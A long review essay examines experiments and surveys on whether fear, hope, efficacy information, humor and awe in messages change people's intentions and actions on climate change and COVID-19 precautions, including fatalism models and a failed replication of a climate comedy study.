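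Raising response efficacy is possible, but it may not be enough to make people intend to act. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 7,624 US adults to one of 17 exercises or to a control group that did none. Four of the exercises explained how much various actions reduce emissions, for example through a quiz or a personal carbon footprint. All four made people rate climate-friendly actions as more effective, but none reliably increased their intentions to take them. Participants rated how effective an action would be if many people took it, so they could learn that a national shift away from flying would help a lot and still doubt that anyone else would stop flying.

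Intentions increased most when participants imagined and wrote about themselves living in a bad future that climate action could have prevented. This exercise also increased fear, anger and perceived risk. Imagining a good future brought about by climate action did not reliably increase intentions. Sinclair and colleagues also found that intentions rose when people planned a specific action or thought of personal benefits, such as better health. These results are all for stated intentions, collected right after the exercise.

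### Videos and actions a month later

McCormick, Aldous and Yarbrough (2024), in *Joy*, followed people for longer. They randomly assigned US participants to watch a segment of one of three productions:

- *Thank You for the Rain*, a documentary about a Kenyan farmer who helps his community cope with climate change.
- *Promised Land*, a drama about a town that stands up to a gas company.
- *The Crown*, a television series, in a segment about deadly coal smog and the British government's response.

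Four weeks later, participants reported which of 12 environmental actions they had taken in the previous two weeks. Four were everyday actions, such as buying environmentally friendly products, and eight were forms of advocacy, such as contacting officials.

The researchers randomized only the video. After adjustment for earlier behavior, viewers of the Kenyan documentary had taken 0.56 more actions than viewers of *The Crown* (95 percent interval −0.07 to 1.19), and viewers of *Promised Land* had taken 0.41 more. Both differences could be due to chance. Because everyone watched something, the study can't show whether any of the videos was better than no video.

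The result in the title is based on participants' emotions, which were not randomly assigned. Right after watching, participants rated eight emotions from 1 to 5. Each extra point of joy was associated with 0.67 more actions four weeks later, and each extra point of fear with 0.37 more. People who enjoy a film about a farmer organizing his neighbors may already be inclined to join things, and adjusting for past behavior only partly accounts for that.

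A rough calculation suggests that the association overstates the effect of joy. The median joy ratings were 3 for the Kenyan documentary and 1 for *The Crown*, and the median fear ratings were 1 and 2, respectively. If the associations were causal, the documentary's viewers would have taken about 2 × 0.67 − 0.37 = 0.97 more actions. The observed difference was a little over half of that, although its interval includes 0.97.

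The study has other limitations. Of 756 people who enrolled, only 352 completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out had been more active beforehand than those who stayed. Participants reported their own actions, and the researchers had excluded people who rejected climate change outright.

Joy in this study was close to hope. In written comments, viewers of the Kenyan documentary used forms of "inspire" 31 times and "hope" 27 times, but "joy" only four times. Across all the videos, 42 of the 53 comments explaining what caused this feeling mentioned a community acting together. McCormick and colleagues therefore recommend showing effective group action. This is a sensible hypothesis, but the experiment did not test it separately.

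### Describing inaction as inevitable

Communicators often say that people have done so little about climate change because evolution left the human mind badly equipped for distant, abstract threats. Readers could take this as a reason to design better institutions or as proof that nothing will change. *Wired to fail?*, an abstract for an August 2026 conference session, describes an experiment on this explanation planned for spring 2026. Participants read either the psychological explanation, an account of successful climate mobilization or a text on an unrelated topic. The researchers then measure climate fatalism, collective efficacy, policy support and intentions to act.

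If readers of the psychological explanation were more fatalistic than readers of the mobilization text, the explanation might still be harmless, because the mobilization text could have reduced fatalism. The explanation would be making the problem worse if its readers were also more fatalistic than readers of the unrelated text.

The design is also relevant to the difference between constructive and fatalistic doubt. In the 2013 surveys, people who thought that others were unwilling to act were slightly more engaged. But the evolutionary explanation implies that people are unable to act, rather than unwilling, and a reader who accepts it may conclude that campaigning is pointless.

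### Solved problems and unfinished efforts

The experiments suggest that evidence that an unfinished effort is working can motivate people to act, because the threat remains and their contribution appears to matter. News that the problem is being solved can make them relax instead, since it makes the threat seem smaller and gives them nothing to do. A campaigner applying these findings would describe how residents got a coal plant closed and which plant is next, and would avoid announcing that emissions have peaked.

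*The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) came closest to testing this distinction. In an online experiment with about 6,000 people, some learned about the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law that subsidizes clean energy. Others watched a short fictional story about political campaigning that served as a loose backstory to the law. News of the law barely strengthened the belief that government responds to citizens (0.07 standard deviations) and did not affect climate advocacy. The story strengthened that belief by 0.5 standard deviations, increased donations to lobbying organizations by 19 percent and increased searches for information about climate marches by 54 percent.

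This is good evidence that people respond more to seeing how campaigners succeed than to hearing that a law has passed. But the story Page and colleagues used also had characters and a plot, which may explain some of the difference. The news of the law didn't reduce advocacy, which counts against the idea that success makes people complacent. That idea rests mainly on Hornsey and Fielding's comparison with bad news and is the less well supported half of the distinction.

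The idea that evidence of effective action motivates people has broader support. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 US adults. The most consistently effective one combined collective efficacy with the emotional rewards of taking part. Compared with a group that saw no message, it raised an index of public advocacy, such as joining marches and sharing videos, by 10 points out of 100 (d = 0.30). It raised an index of political advocacy, such as signing petitions and writing to representatives, by 6 points (d = 0.16).

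Participants' politeness may explain part of that gain. In the supplement to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, Goldwert and Vlasceanu describe an exercise that came close to coaching. Participants said whether they thought sharing a video, donating or marching could help fight climate change. The program replied "Wrong!" to anyone who doubted that sharing or donating would help, and gave reasons, such as the role of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, in winning climate policies. Soon afterwards, the same participants could share a video, donate and commit to marching.

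Other messages did best on the two outcomes that required real action. A patriotic appeal was the most effective at getting people to write a letter to their representative, which the researchers delivered. It raised the odds of writing by 27 percent, which would take the share of writers from 41 percent in the control group to about 47 percent. An appeal to keep America's nature pure increased donations the most. It also increased financial support among Republicans, whom most of the messages barely affected.

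Hope may also work better alongside distress than in place of it. *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action*, a preprint that reanalyzes the same 31,324 responses, found that advocacy increased most after messages that produced both negative emotions, such as anger and guilt, and positive ones, such as hope and pride. A further experiment with 1,986 adults varied emotional content and efficacy information separately, and the combination increased advocacy the most. These studies don't show how long the effects last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter responded, which was too few to tell.

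## A COVID-19 experiment in which higher risk estimates weakened precautions

In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020) varied a single number, an expert estimate of how infectious the coronavirus was, whereas most of the climate experiments varied a message's mood or advice. They surveyed 3,610 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between March 26 and 29, 2020, days after Britain went into lockdown, and gave two thirds of them either a higher or a lower estimate. People who read the higher estimate were slightly less willing to take precautions than people who read the lower one, which Akesson and colleagues call the fatalism effect.

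### Two estimates of infectiousness

Epidemiologists measure infectiousness by R0, the average number of people one infected person infects. Published estimates for the new virus ranged from 1 to 6 at the time, so the researchers could truthfully tell one group that studies put the number at two (the lower bound) and another that studies put it at five (the upper bound). A graphic showed three rounds of transmission, the last of which adds 8 cases at two infections per person and 125 at five. A control group saw no estimate.

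Participants' own guesses were much higher. Before reading anything, they thought on average that one patient would infect 28 others. Their answers also implied that almost 11 percent of infected people would die, when official US estimates were between 1.8 and 3.4 percent.

The messages only partly corrected these beliefs. The average guess was 29 in the control group, 26 among people told five and 21 among people told two. The most common answer in each message group was the number its members had just read, but 46 percent of those told five and 61 percent of those told two still gave a number above six.

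Participants then rated how likely they were to take three precautions over the next week, and how likely they would be to take them two months later if the outbreak continued. The table shows how much the share who were willing differed between people told five and people told two.

| Precaution | Next seven days | In two months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding people in high-risk groups | −2.3 points | −2.6 points |
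| Washing hands frequently | −0.6 points (could be chance) | −1.3 points |
| Working from home | −2.8 points (could be chance) | −1.9 points (could be chance) |

These changes are small and start from a very high level. Among people told that a patient infects two others, about 93 percent were willing to avoid high-risk people and 98 percent to wash their hands. Average beliefs in the two message groups differed by about five infections, so the 2.6-point drop is roughly half a point for each additional person that someone thinks a patient will infect. When the researchers reweighted their sample to match the population by age, gender and location, only the result for handwashing two months ahead remained significant at the 5 percent level.

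Dividing one difference by the other assumes that the messages affected willingness to take precautions only through beliefs about infectiousness. But people given the higher estimate of five were also 5.3 percentage points less likely to feel optimistic about their future, and this may have made them less willing. Akesson and colleagues named the effect after fatalism but did not measure it, because they did not ask whether participants expected the precautions to work.

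The comparison with the control group matters even more. Both messages lowered the average estimate, because even "five" was reassuring to someone who had guessed 28. In the control group, 90.1 percent were willing to avoid high-risk people in two months. That share was 3.9 points higher among people told "two" and 1.3 points higher among people told "five", though the smaller gain could be due to chance. An effect of half a point per infection predicts gains of 3.9 and 1.4 points, very close to those observed. For the next seven days, the predictions fit less well, and neither message group clearly differed from the control group.

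In the experiment, a reassuring correction made people somewhat more willing to take precautions. Even the higher estimate was worse than expected only for the minority who had guessed below five, so the experiment provides little direct evidence that an alarming message makes people give up.

### How giving up can be a rational choice

Akesson and colleagues explain the effect with a model of someone deciding whether to socialize. Let b be her chance of catching the virus even if she keeps her distance, for instance while buying food. Let s be the chance that her friends would infect her if she saw them. Keeping her distance helps only if her friends would have infected her and nothing else would have, so it lowers her risk by s(1 − b). She socializes if she values the company more than that reduction.

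A belief that the virus is more infectious raises both b and s. The rise in s makes distancing more valuable, but the rise in b makes it less valuable. Suppose one person starts with b = 0.2 and s = 0.3. Distancing lowers her risk by 24 percentage points (0.3 × 0.8). If both chances rise by 10 points, it lowers her risk by 28 points (0.4 × 0.7), so she has more reason to stay home. Another person starts with 0.6 for both, and distancing also lowers his risk by 24 points (0.6 × 0.4). After the same rise, it lowers his risk by only 21 points (0.7 × 0.3), so he has less reason to stay home.

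Differentiating s(1 − b) with respect to perceived infectiousness shows that, in general, the benefit of distancing falls when b + k × s is greater than 1, where k is the rate at which b rises divided by the rate at which s rises. If they rise at the same rate (k = 1), fatalism is possible only for someone who thinks she has at least a 75 percent chance of infection if she socializes. If b, the unavoidable risk, rises ten times as fast as s, the threshold can be as low as 10 percent.

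The same reasoning applies to protecting others, since someone who thinks that an elderly relative will catch the virus anyway has less reason to cancel a visit. The researchers also mention a version for whole populations, based on a standard epidemic model in which the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0. Cutting R0 from 3 to 2 reduces that share from 30 to 15 percent, while cutting it from 26 to 25 reduces it by only half a percentage point, from about 84 percent. A person who believes that each patient infects 26 others could reasonably conclude that slowing the virus a little would achieve almost nothing.

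### An illustration with contacts

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that every contact carries the same independent risk of infection, p. The chance of avoiding infection over n contacts is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of infection is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Someone who usually has 100 contacts in a season considers cutting them to 50.

| Risk per contact (p) | Infection risk with 100 contacts | Infection risk with 50 contacts | Benefit of halving contacts |
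|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 4.9% | about 5 points |
| 0.02 | 87% | 64% | 23 points |
| 0.1 | 99.997% | 99.5% | half a point |

Halving contacts from 100 to 50 helps most when the risk per contact is about 0.014, where it lowers the chance of infection from 75 to 50 percent. Above that risk, the more dangerous each contact seems, the less worthwhile it is to halve their number. The 75 percent matches the threshold in the researchers' model because the contacts this person keeps and the ones she gives up are equally risky.

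A person who believes the last row and goes on meeting friends may be calm and reasoning correctly from a wrong estimate of the risk. This differs from fear control, in which people avoid or deny a threat to manage their feelings about it. A more accurate estimate would help her, but soothing her would not.

Drastic precautions still help in the last row, even though modest ones do little. Cutting contacts from 100 to 5 at p = 0.1 lowers the risk of infection by 59 points, to 41 percent. Belief in an extreme danger can therefore be a reason to take drastic measures if they seem possible, or to give up if they don't.

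### Telling people that distancing works

Hayes and Clerk ran their two-essay experiment the same week. The optimistic essay, which argued that distancing worked, made readers less fatalistic and strengthened their intentions to keep their distance. The fatalistic essay, which questioned whether people were willing to distance for two years, made readers slightly more fatalistic but didn't change their intentions.

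Hayes and Clerk estimate that the fatalistic essay slightly lowered support for distancing by making readers more fatalistic, but raised it by about as much in some other way. They suggest that some readers resented being told to give up and became more determined. They used measures of self-esteem and of sensitivity to reward and punishment to look for a type of person who reacted this way, but didn't find one.

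The second effect may not exist. The loss is inferred from the strong correlation between fatalism and intentions, but the questionnaires used to measure them overlap. The fatalism questionnaire had an item on whether staying home could "make all the difference," and the intentions questionnaire had one on whether people planned to stay isolated. If this overlap inflates the correlation, the estimated loss is too large, and so is the hidden gain needed to cancel it out.

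Readers of the optimistic essay felt more insecure than people who had read nothing (d = 0.21) and were no less afraid or anxious, so the essay did not work by calming them. In Feldman and Hart's climate experiment, by contrast, efficacy paragraphs reduced fear among moderates. The COVID-19 result shows that a message can strengthen intentions without making the danger seem smaller, provided that it gives people reason to think the remedy works.

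### Whether fear produces fatalism

According to the extended parallel process model, some fatalism may be a defense against fear. *An application of the extended parallel process model to protective behaviors* (Yoon, You and Shon, 2022) tested this with a survey of 813 adults in Seoul in April and May 2020. It treated fatalism as a fear-control response and measured it with three statements, such as "Whether I get infected or not is a matter of luck."

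Fatalism was slightly higher among people who thought an infection would seriously harm them (β = 0.085) and lower among people who felt able to keep their distance (β = −0.126). Both results were in the predicted direction, but the model's 13 variables, which included age, income and health, explained only 3.0 percent of the variation in fatalism. People who thought they were likely to be infected were not detectably more fatalistic, and neither were people who doubted that the precautions helped.

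That last result is odd if fatalism is the belief that nothing one does matters. The likely reason is that Yoon and colleagues asked whether precautions prevented the spread of the virus, whereas two of their three fatalism statements were about one's own infection. A person can believe that masks slow an epidemic and still think that whether she gets infected is a matter of luck. The survey was also a weak test of the theory, which predicts fear control when people perceive a high threat and low efficacy together, because the researchers estimated only the separate effect of each belief.

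Other surveys fit the theory less well. Bachem, Tsur and colleagues (2020), in *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal*, surveyed 595 people in Switzerland and 639 in Israel, recruited mainly through social media. In Switzerland, people who feared COVID-19 more were less fatalistic, and in Israel the two were unrelated. Fear may still have made some of the Swiss participants fatalistic if their fatalism then reduced their fear, as Hayes and Clerk would expect. But the results make it hard to treat fatalism as a sign that someone is frightened.

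Fatalistic people do not always oppose public measures, either. Wang (2024), in *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, surveyed 460 people in China in June 2022 and 450 that December. Fatalistic people supported the country's "zero-COVID" policy of lockdowns and mass testing more than others did. Wang had expected them to want the policy ended because they would see the fight as lost. Perhaps they felt unable to protect themselves but believed the government could, and so wanted it to act.

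### Worry, confidence and compliance

Many other surveys found that worried people were more careful. *COVID-19 risk perception and public compliance with preventive measures* (Abu Hatab, Krautscheid and Amuakwa-Mensah, 2023) found this for masks, distancing and handwashing in Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Sudan and Tunisia. *To comply or not comply* (Kleitman, Fullerton and colleagues, 2021) classed about 90 percent of 1,575 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States as compliant and the rest as non-compliant. The compliant group worried more and also considered the measures effective.

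The largest of these studies is *Compliance without fear* (Jørgensen, Bor and Petersen, 2021), which covers 26,508 people in eight Western democracies during the first wave. People who felt more threatened took more precautions in every country, and so did people who felt able to follow the advice. The researchers also interviewed some participants repeatedly and found evidence that a rise in a person's self-efficacy increased their protective behavior.

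Jørgensen and colleagues also found that fear made little difference among people who felt capable. This contradicts the extended parallel process model, in which threat should motivate capable people most. It also contradicts the experiments that Peters and colleagues pooled, in which threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. People who felt capable may already have been taking most precautions, so fear could add little. The finding suggests that authorities may not need to frighten people if they build their confidence.

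*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (Dorison and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that tested whether a more worrying message would have any effect. Over 500 researchers recruited 15,929 people in 84 countries between April and September 2020. Everyone read the same four recommendations: stay home, avoid unnecessary shops, cover your mouth and nose in public, and isolate after exposure. Half read that there was "so much to gain" and that taking these steps would protect them and others. The other half read that there was "so much to lose" and that not taking them would endanger them and others.

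The loss version raised anxiety from 2.30 to 2.58 on a five-point scale (d = 0.25). That increase is nearly one and a half times the difference between people who had been exposed to the virus and people who had not. But three other differences could be due to chance. Intentions to follow the recommendations rose by only 0.03 points out of seven (d = 0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 0.07), support for stronger government measures rose by 0.04 points, and the share of people who wanted more information fell by 1.2 percentage points.

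Intentions averaged 6.47 out of 7, so they could hardly have risen. They could have fallen a long way, but the extra anxiety did not lower them. Support for government measures averaged 5.67 and could have moved either way. This is good evidence that a little more anxiety neither mobilizes people nor makes them give up, at least straight after a single message. It is weaker evidence about doom messages, because both versions told readers what to do and implied that it worked, and average anxiety remained low even after the loss version.

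### Why the results differ

The two large experiments are easier to reconcile with each other than with the surveys. Dorison and colleagues changed how people felt without telling them anything new about the virus or the precautions, and this hardly affected their intentions. Intentions changed slightly when Akesson and colleagues changed a number that affects how much a precaution achieves. Worried people in the surveys may have been more careful for other reasons, such as living near an outbreak or having friends who took the virus seriously.

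The contact illustration suggests another explanation: a higher risk estimate makes precautions more worthwhile when people think the risk is low or moderate, but less worthwhile when they think it is overwhelming. Surveys that find a positive link may include few people in the overwhelmed group. Akesson and colleagues checked whether their effect depended on participants' initial guesses. Each additional infection lowered willingness to avoid high-risk people over the next week by 0.2 points among those who had first guessed up to 33, and by 1.2 points among those who had guessed between 33 and 66. The larger drop among people with higher guesses fits the explanation, but both estimates could easily be due to chance. A separate test found no sign that the relationship was curved.

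The studies disagree partly because they used different questionnaires. Fatalism accounted for about 61 percent of the variation in intentions in Hayes and Clerk's experiment (r = −0.78), but less than 1 percent of the variation in social distancing in the Seoul survey (r = −0.09). The American participants rated closely related statements about stopping the virus and supporting distancing, while those in Seoul rated statements about luck and then reported what they had done in the past week. A message that lowers scores on the American scale may have little effect on what people do.

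The link between perceived risk and compliance also seems to depend on timing, though not in a simple way. *Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism for compliance* (Sætrevik and Bjørkheim, 2022) found that perceived risk had only a small positive association with compliance among 4,083 people in the first weeks of Norway's lockdown. The belief that the measures protected others was more important. *Relationship between perceived risk and compliance with infection control measures* (Bjørkheim, Hystad and Sætrevik, 2026) analyzed four surveys from Norway's first pandemic year. Risk perception and compliance were associated in only one of them, and neither predicted the other in the next survey. The Loop's *Coronavirus restrictions* describes a study that used seven surveys in Austria, Britain and Germany to test whether fear drives compliance early in a crisis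 and trust in government drives it later. The study did not find this shift.

Whether people take a precaution may depend more on how demanding it is than on how afraid they are. *A longitudinal study of COVID-19 preventive behavior fatigue in Hong Kong* followed residents for nine months. By the end, nearly all wore masks in public, and handwashing was still common. But 41.7 percent had gone back to using public transport and visiting public places as much as before the pandemic, although deaths and daily cases were rising. Fatalism is one possible reason, but people may also have needed to get to work or grown tired of staying in.

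Nearly all of this evidence is based on what people said they did or would do. In a pandemic, when everyone knows the approved answer, such reports probably overstate compliance and hide differences between messages. *Perceived infection risk, infection exposure, and compliance to infection control measures* comes closer to measuring a real outcome, because it compares some of Norway's first COVID-19 patients with a national sample. The patients perceived less risk and rated their compliance with official advice lower (3.82 against 4.66). This fits the view that people who see little danger take fewer precautions and get infected. But the patients answered after they had fallen ill, which may have changed how they remembered their behavior, and they had traveled abroad more often. When the researchers averaged eight questions about specific advice, the COVID-19 patients did not score significantly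 lower than people in treatment for other illnesses.

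## Comedy and fear in climate videos

The COVID-19 experiments compared serious messages with one another. Science communicators have also tried comedy, hoping that jokes can convey the danger without driving people away. Much of the experimental evidence on climate comedy comes from Chris Skurka, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, and his collaborators. Their first experiment suggested that a funny video could make young people more willing to act, as a frightening one did, but their later work makes that doubtful.

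### One weather forecast in three tones

In *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned young adults to watch one of three climate videos or a control video. The researchers developed the climate videos, which were mock weather forecasts, with the Chicago improv theater Second City. An actor playing a meteorologist named Bob Smith described heavy rain, droughts, deadly wildfires and coastal flooding. According to Inside the Greenhouse's *Can climate change humour spur political engagement?*, the three forecasts contained the same information and differed only in delivery, which was funny, frightening or neutral. Hoey reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, in *Fear, Fun or Facts*, that the funny one imitated *The Late Show with Stephen Colbert*.

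The frightening and funny forecasts both produced stronger intentions to engage in climate activism than the control video, but only the frightening one directly raised perceived risk. Humor seemed to make viewers more willing to act without making the danger look greater, which would be useful to campaigners who worry that fear makes people turn away. The neutral forecast did the most to help viewers understand why the climate is changing.

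The effects on intentions and perceived risk also depended on age, which journalists emphasized. Jeff Niederdeppe told Hoey that humor worked best at inspiring people aged 18 to 24 to take action, such as joining rallies and volunteering, while fear made viewers of all ages more willing to contact officials. Inside the Greenhouse reported that the funny forecast made 18-year-olds 22 percent more willing to engage in activism.

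The 22 percent figure is probably a relative increase in an average rating rather than the share of viewers whom the video persuaded. In a later survey by Skurka's group, activism intentions averaged 3.83 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.88. A 22 percent increase on that scale would be 0.84 points, or d = 0.45, which is larger than the average effect of fear appeals (d = 0.29). However, the 22 percent figure describes the youngest viewers, who responded best to humor, so the effect on the whole sample was presumably smaller.

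### The replication

Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2022; first published online in 2021), in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, repeated the experiment with the same videos, questions and design and a similar sample. They preregistered the study by recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives a positive result.

| Question | Original experiment | Replication |
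|---|---|---|
| Did the frightening forecast raise activism intentions? | Yes | No |
| Did the funny forecast raise activism intentions? | Yes | No |
| Did the frightening forecast raise perceived risk? | Yes | No |
| Did the funny forecast raise perceived risk? | It depended on age | Only at ages 18 to 21.9 |

None of the main effects of humor or fear recurred. The age pattern in the last row did recur, but it concerns how risky young viewers considered climate change, whereas the news stories were about their willingness to act.

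The age cutoff of 21.9 looks like the output of a procedure that finds the range of ages at which an effect is statistically significant. If so, it doesn't mark a sudden change in people's sense of humor at that age, and a larger sample would have produced a different cutoff.

The original effect may have been real even though the replication failed. Skurka and colleagues consider several explanations, including the difficulty of studying an issue that changes quickly. Young people held climate strikes in 185 countries in September 2019, between the two publications. By the time of the replication, many may have heard so much about climate change that another forecast added little. The original result may also have been partly due to chance. Either way, campaigners have no good reason to expect a funny forecast to produce more activists today.

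The positive result is still cited without the negative one. The two news stories predate the replication, so they could not have mentioned it. But Skurka, Eng and Oliver (2022), in *On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals*, also cite the original experiment as "promising evidence" for humor, without mentioning in their case for comedy that the effect on intentions failed to replicate.

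### Jokes and indignation on late-night television

Late-night hosts are often angry as well as funny, so comparing a real comedy segment with no segment can't show whether the jokes or the anger affected viewers. To separate the two, Skurka, Niederdeppe and Robin Nabi edited a climate segment from *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* into four versions for *Kimmel on Climate* (2019): one with both humor and indignation, one with only humor, one with only indignation and one with neither. A fifth group served as a control. The participants were more than 1,200 young adults in the United States, or about 240 per group if the groups were equal. With groups of that size, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 0.2 standard deviations between any two.

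Pullano reports in *Humor helped 90% of subjects feel more hopeful about climate change* that the humor-only version made viewers less angry about climate change, and that they rated it as less informative. Losing that anger may also remove a reason to act. In the large US megastudy of climate messages, advocacy rose most after messages that produced both negative emotions, including anger, and positive ones.

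The gap in perceived risk between Democrats and Republicans was narrower when the segment avoided humor, probably because comedians often make fun of climate skeptics and people rarely enjoy jokes about their own group. But the gap can narrow because Republicans become more worried or because Democrats become less worried, and only the first would help a campaign.

*Kimmel on Climate* concludes that a late-night host can affect risk perception and intentions "under certain conditions." Popular accounts tend to omit those conditions. For example, National Geographic's *To challenge misguided beliefs about science, try satire* describes the study as showing that a Kimmel segment led viewers to perceive greater risks.

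### Awe and humor with the same pictures

The 2022 experiment avoided partisan jokes. Skurka and colleagues showed 1,507 US adults, about a third of them Republicans and a third Democrats, a video of just over a minute. One group saw waterfalls, snowy mountains, forests and the night sky, set to uplifting music meant to inspire awe. A second group saw the same footage narrated by an improv comedian, who parodied nature documentaries and gave voices to the scenery ("I'm a sinkhole and I'm dangerous!"). Both videos ended with a request to take action on climate change or air pollution. A control group watched travel tips or footage of factories.

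The table gives the gain over the control group in standard deviations (d), converted from the published regression coefficients assuming the three groups were the same size.

| Outcome | Funny narration | Awe-inspiring music |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Perceived risk | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Support for low-carbon policies | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.23 |
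| Intentions to engage in activism | 0.11 (could be chance) | 0.34 |
| Intentions to change one's own behavior | 0.04 (could be chance) | 0.23 |

Skurka and colleagues conclude that humor can change what people believe about climate change, while awe can also change what they support and intend to do. Their case for awe is fairly strong, because awe had a larger effect than humor on policy support and both kinds of intention even though the pictures were identical. Whether humor affects beliefs more than intentions is less clear. Its effects on belief (0.13) and activism intentions (0.11) were nearly the same, but the margin of error was about 0.12, so only the first was statistically significant. The researchers also tested five outcomes, and neither of humor's two positive results would pass the stricter threshold that statisticians often recommend for five tests.

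The experiment tested only mildly funny narration. Viewers rated their amusement at 4.10 on a seven-point scale, just above the midpoint, compared with 3.69 for the control videos about travel and factories. Because the control videos had nothing to do with nature, the small gains in belief and perceived risk may have come from the scenery or the closing request rather than the jokes.

Humor increased belief in climate change among Republicans (d of about 0.28), although Skurka and colleagues had expected it to work only on Democrats. The increase among Democrats was smaller and could be due to chance, and there was no effect on independents. The researchers had not preregistered these subgroup results, but they are at least consistent with the idea that conservatives object more to being the target of a joke than to jokes about the environment.

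### Why people dismiss a joke

Viewers can enjoy a joke and understand its point without changing their minds. Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne offered an influential account of this in 2007 that can be applied to a comedian's routine about rising seas.

1. A viewer pays attention, likes the comedian and argues back less than she would against a lecture.
2. She decides that the comedian was only joking and that the routine is no reason to revise her opinion. This is message discounting, and it can cancel the benefits of the first step.
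3. Weeks later, she may remember the point about rising seas but forget that it came from a comedy routine. Her reason for dismissing it is gone, and her opinion shifts.

Psychologists call the delayed change in the last step a sleeper effect. It requires people to forget the reason for discounting the content faster than they forget the content itself. Suppose the content would shift a viewer's opinion by 0.20 standard deviations, but discounting reduces the shift by 0.15, leaving 0.05. If she later forgets half the content and the entire reason for discounting it, the effect grows to 0.10. If she forgets half of each, it shrinks to 0.025. Comedy may be unlikely to produce a sleeper effect, since people often remember the punch line best.

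If sleeper effects, in which persuasion grows over time, were common, experiments that question people right after a video would underestimate comedy's effect. *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 89 studies of humor and persuasion, found no support for sleeper effects, so campaigns shouldn't count on humor becoming more persuasive later.

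*Using humor to engage the public on climate change* (2019) describes an experiment with 141 people that compared two satirical videos. The Onion's video ironically claimed that global warming is a hoax. The Weather Channel's video made fun of both people who accept human-caused climate change and people who reject it. Viewers quickly discounted the Weather Channel video. They thought more about The Onion's video and also argued against it more.

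The ironic video pretends to argue that climate change is a hoax, so viewers who argue against its literal claim are making the case for climate science. More arguing is therefore not necessarily the bad sign it would normally be for a persuasive message. The study was also too small to reliably detect differences below about half a standard deviation, and the two videos differed in many ways besides how many sides they mocked.

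Discounting implies that a joke does not change people's opinions. *Not a Problem* (McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach, 2015) suggests that a joke may do harm by signaling that a situation is not serious. The researchers showed people matched pairs of public service announcements, one funny and one not, and they considered the social problem less important to solve after the funny version. The researchers then worked with a nonprofit that wanted to improve young adults' knowledge of sexual health. Its funny announcements prompted less searching for health information than a serious one.

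This second experiment is valuable because it measured something people did. Both experiments compared funny announcements with serious ones and found the funny ones less effective. This doesn't show that humor did harm, and a funny announcement might still be better than none.

### What humor does on average

In a meta-analysis, Walter and colleagues found that humor had a weak average effect on persuasion (r = 0.13). The effect was strongest for knowledge (0.23) and weaker for attitudes (0.12) and intentions (0.09). They found no effect on behavior, according to a summary by Skurka and colleagues. Converted to d, the unit used in the fear appeal studies, these correlations are about 0.26 overall, 0.47 for knowledge, 0.24 for attitudes and 0.18 for intentions.

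The overall figure is close to the 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals, but the two averages combine different outcomes, so their similarity doesn't show that jokes and threats persuade about equally well. The fear appeal figure combines attitudes, intentions and behavior, and humor's effect on each is below 0.29. The original studies also used different comparison messages, so neither average shows what would happen if a campaign replaced a frightening advertisement with a funny one.

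In their meta-analysis, Walter and colleagues found that moderately funny messages persuaded people more than messages with very little humor or a great deal. Parody was the only style that changed attitudes (r = 0.22) and intentions (r = 0.14). The result for intentions is equivalent to a gain of about 0.28 standard deviations, so the nature parodies' gains of 0.11 and 0.04 were surprisingly small. One explanation is that the jokes had little to do with climate change. In the meta-analysis, humor related to the topic was more effective among people who were highly involved in it.

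In *An Inconvenient Joke?*, Kaltenbacher and Drews (2020) reviewed research on humor in climate and environmental communication without statistically pooling the results. According to Skurka and colleagues, they found generally positive effects on awareness, beliefs and learning. Kaltenbacher and Drews also note that most studies address the general population and pay little attention to particular groups. Skurka and colleagues object that much climate humor research has relied on young adults, who respond especially well to comedy. Both descriptions can be true if researchers recruit students and then draw conclusions about the public, in which case the positive results probably overstate how an average adult would respond.

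A later review, *Seeing the funny side* (2023), reports more mixed results. It finds that environmental humor largely succeeds in gaining attention and changing perceptions but has less influence on behavior, and that people with little interest in the topic benefit most. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that topical jokes work better on highly involved people. Perhaps involved people put more effort into working out a joke's argument, while uninterested people learn more because they started out knowing less.

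Newer work focuses on why the results vary so much. *The Effects of Humor in the Media* (Miczo and Zhao, 2026) reviewed 47 articles and found that most compared one funny item with one unfunny item without varying any particular feature of the humor. Two such items may also differ in length, speaker, facts and production quality, any of which could explain the result. Skurka's forecasts, edited segments and shared nature footage control these differences better and have produced some of the more modest findings.

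In *Engaging the dismissive* (2023), climate messages with different kinds of humor amused viewers about equally. The link between hope and support for climate action depended on how concerned people already were.

The audience may matter more than the type of joke. The University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026) reports on research by Nick Carcioppolo, who studies health persuasion. Carcioppolo used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups by the pattern of their answers, and found that some groups are more open to persuasion through humor than others. If a joke persuades one group and puts off another, the average effect could be near zero even though both groups responded. Researchers have to identify the groups in advance, though, because almost any experiment will contain some subgroup that appears to respond.

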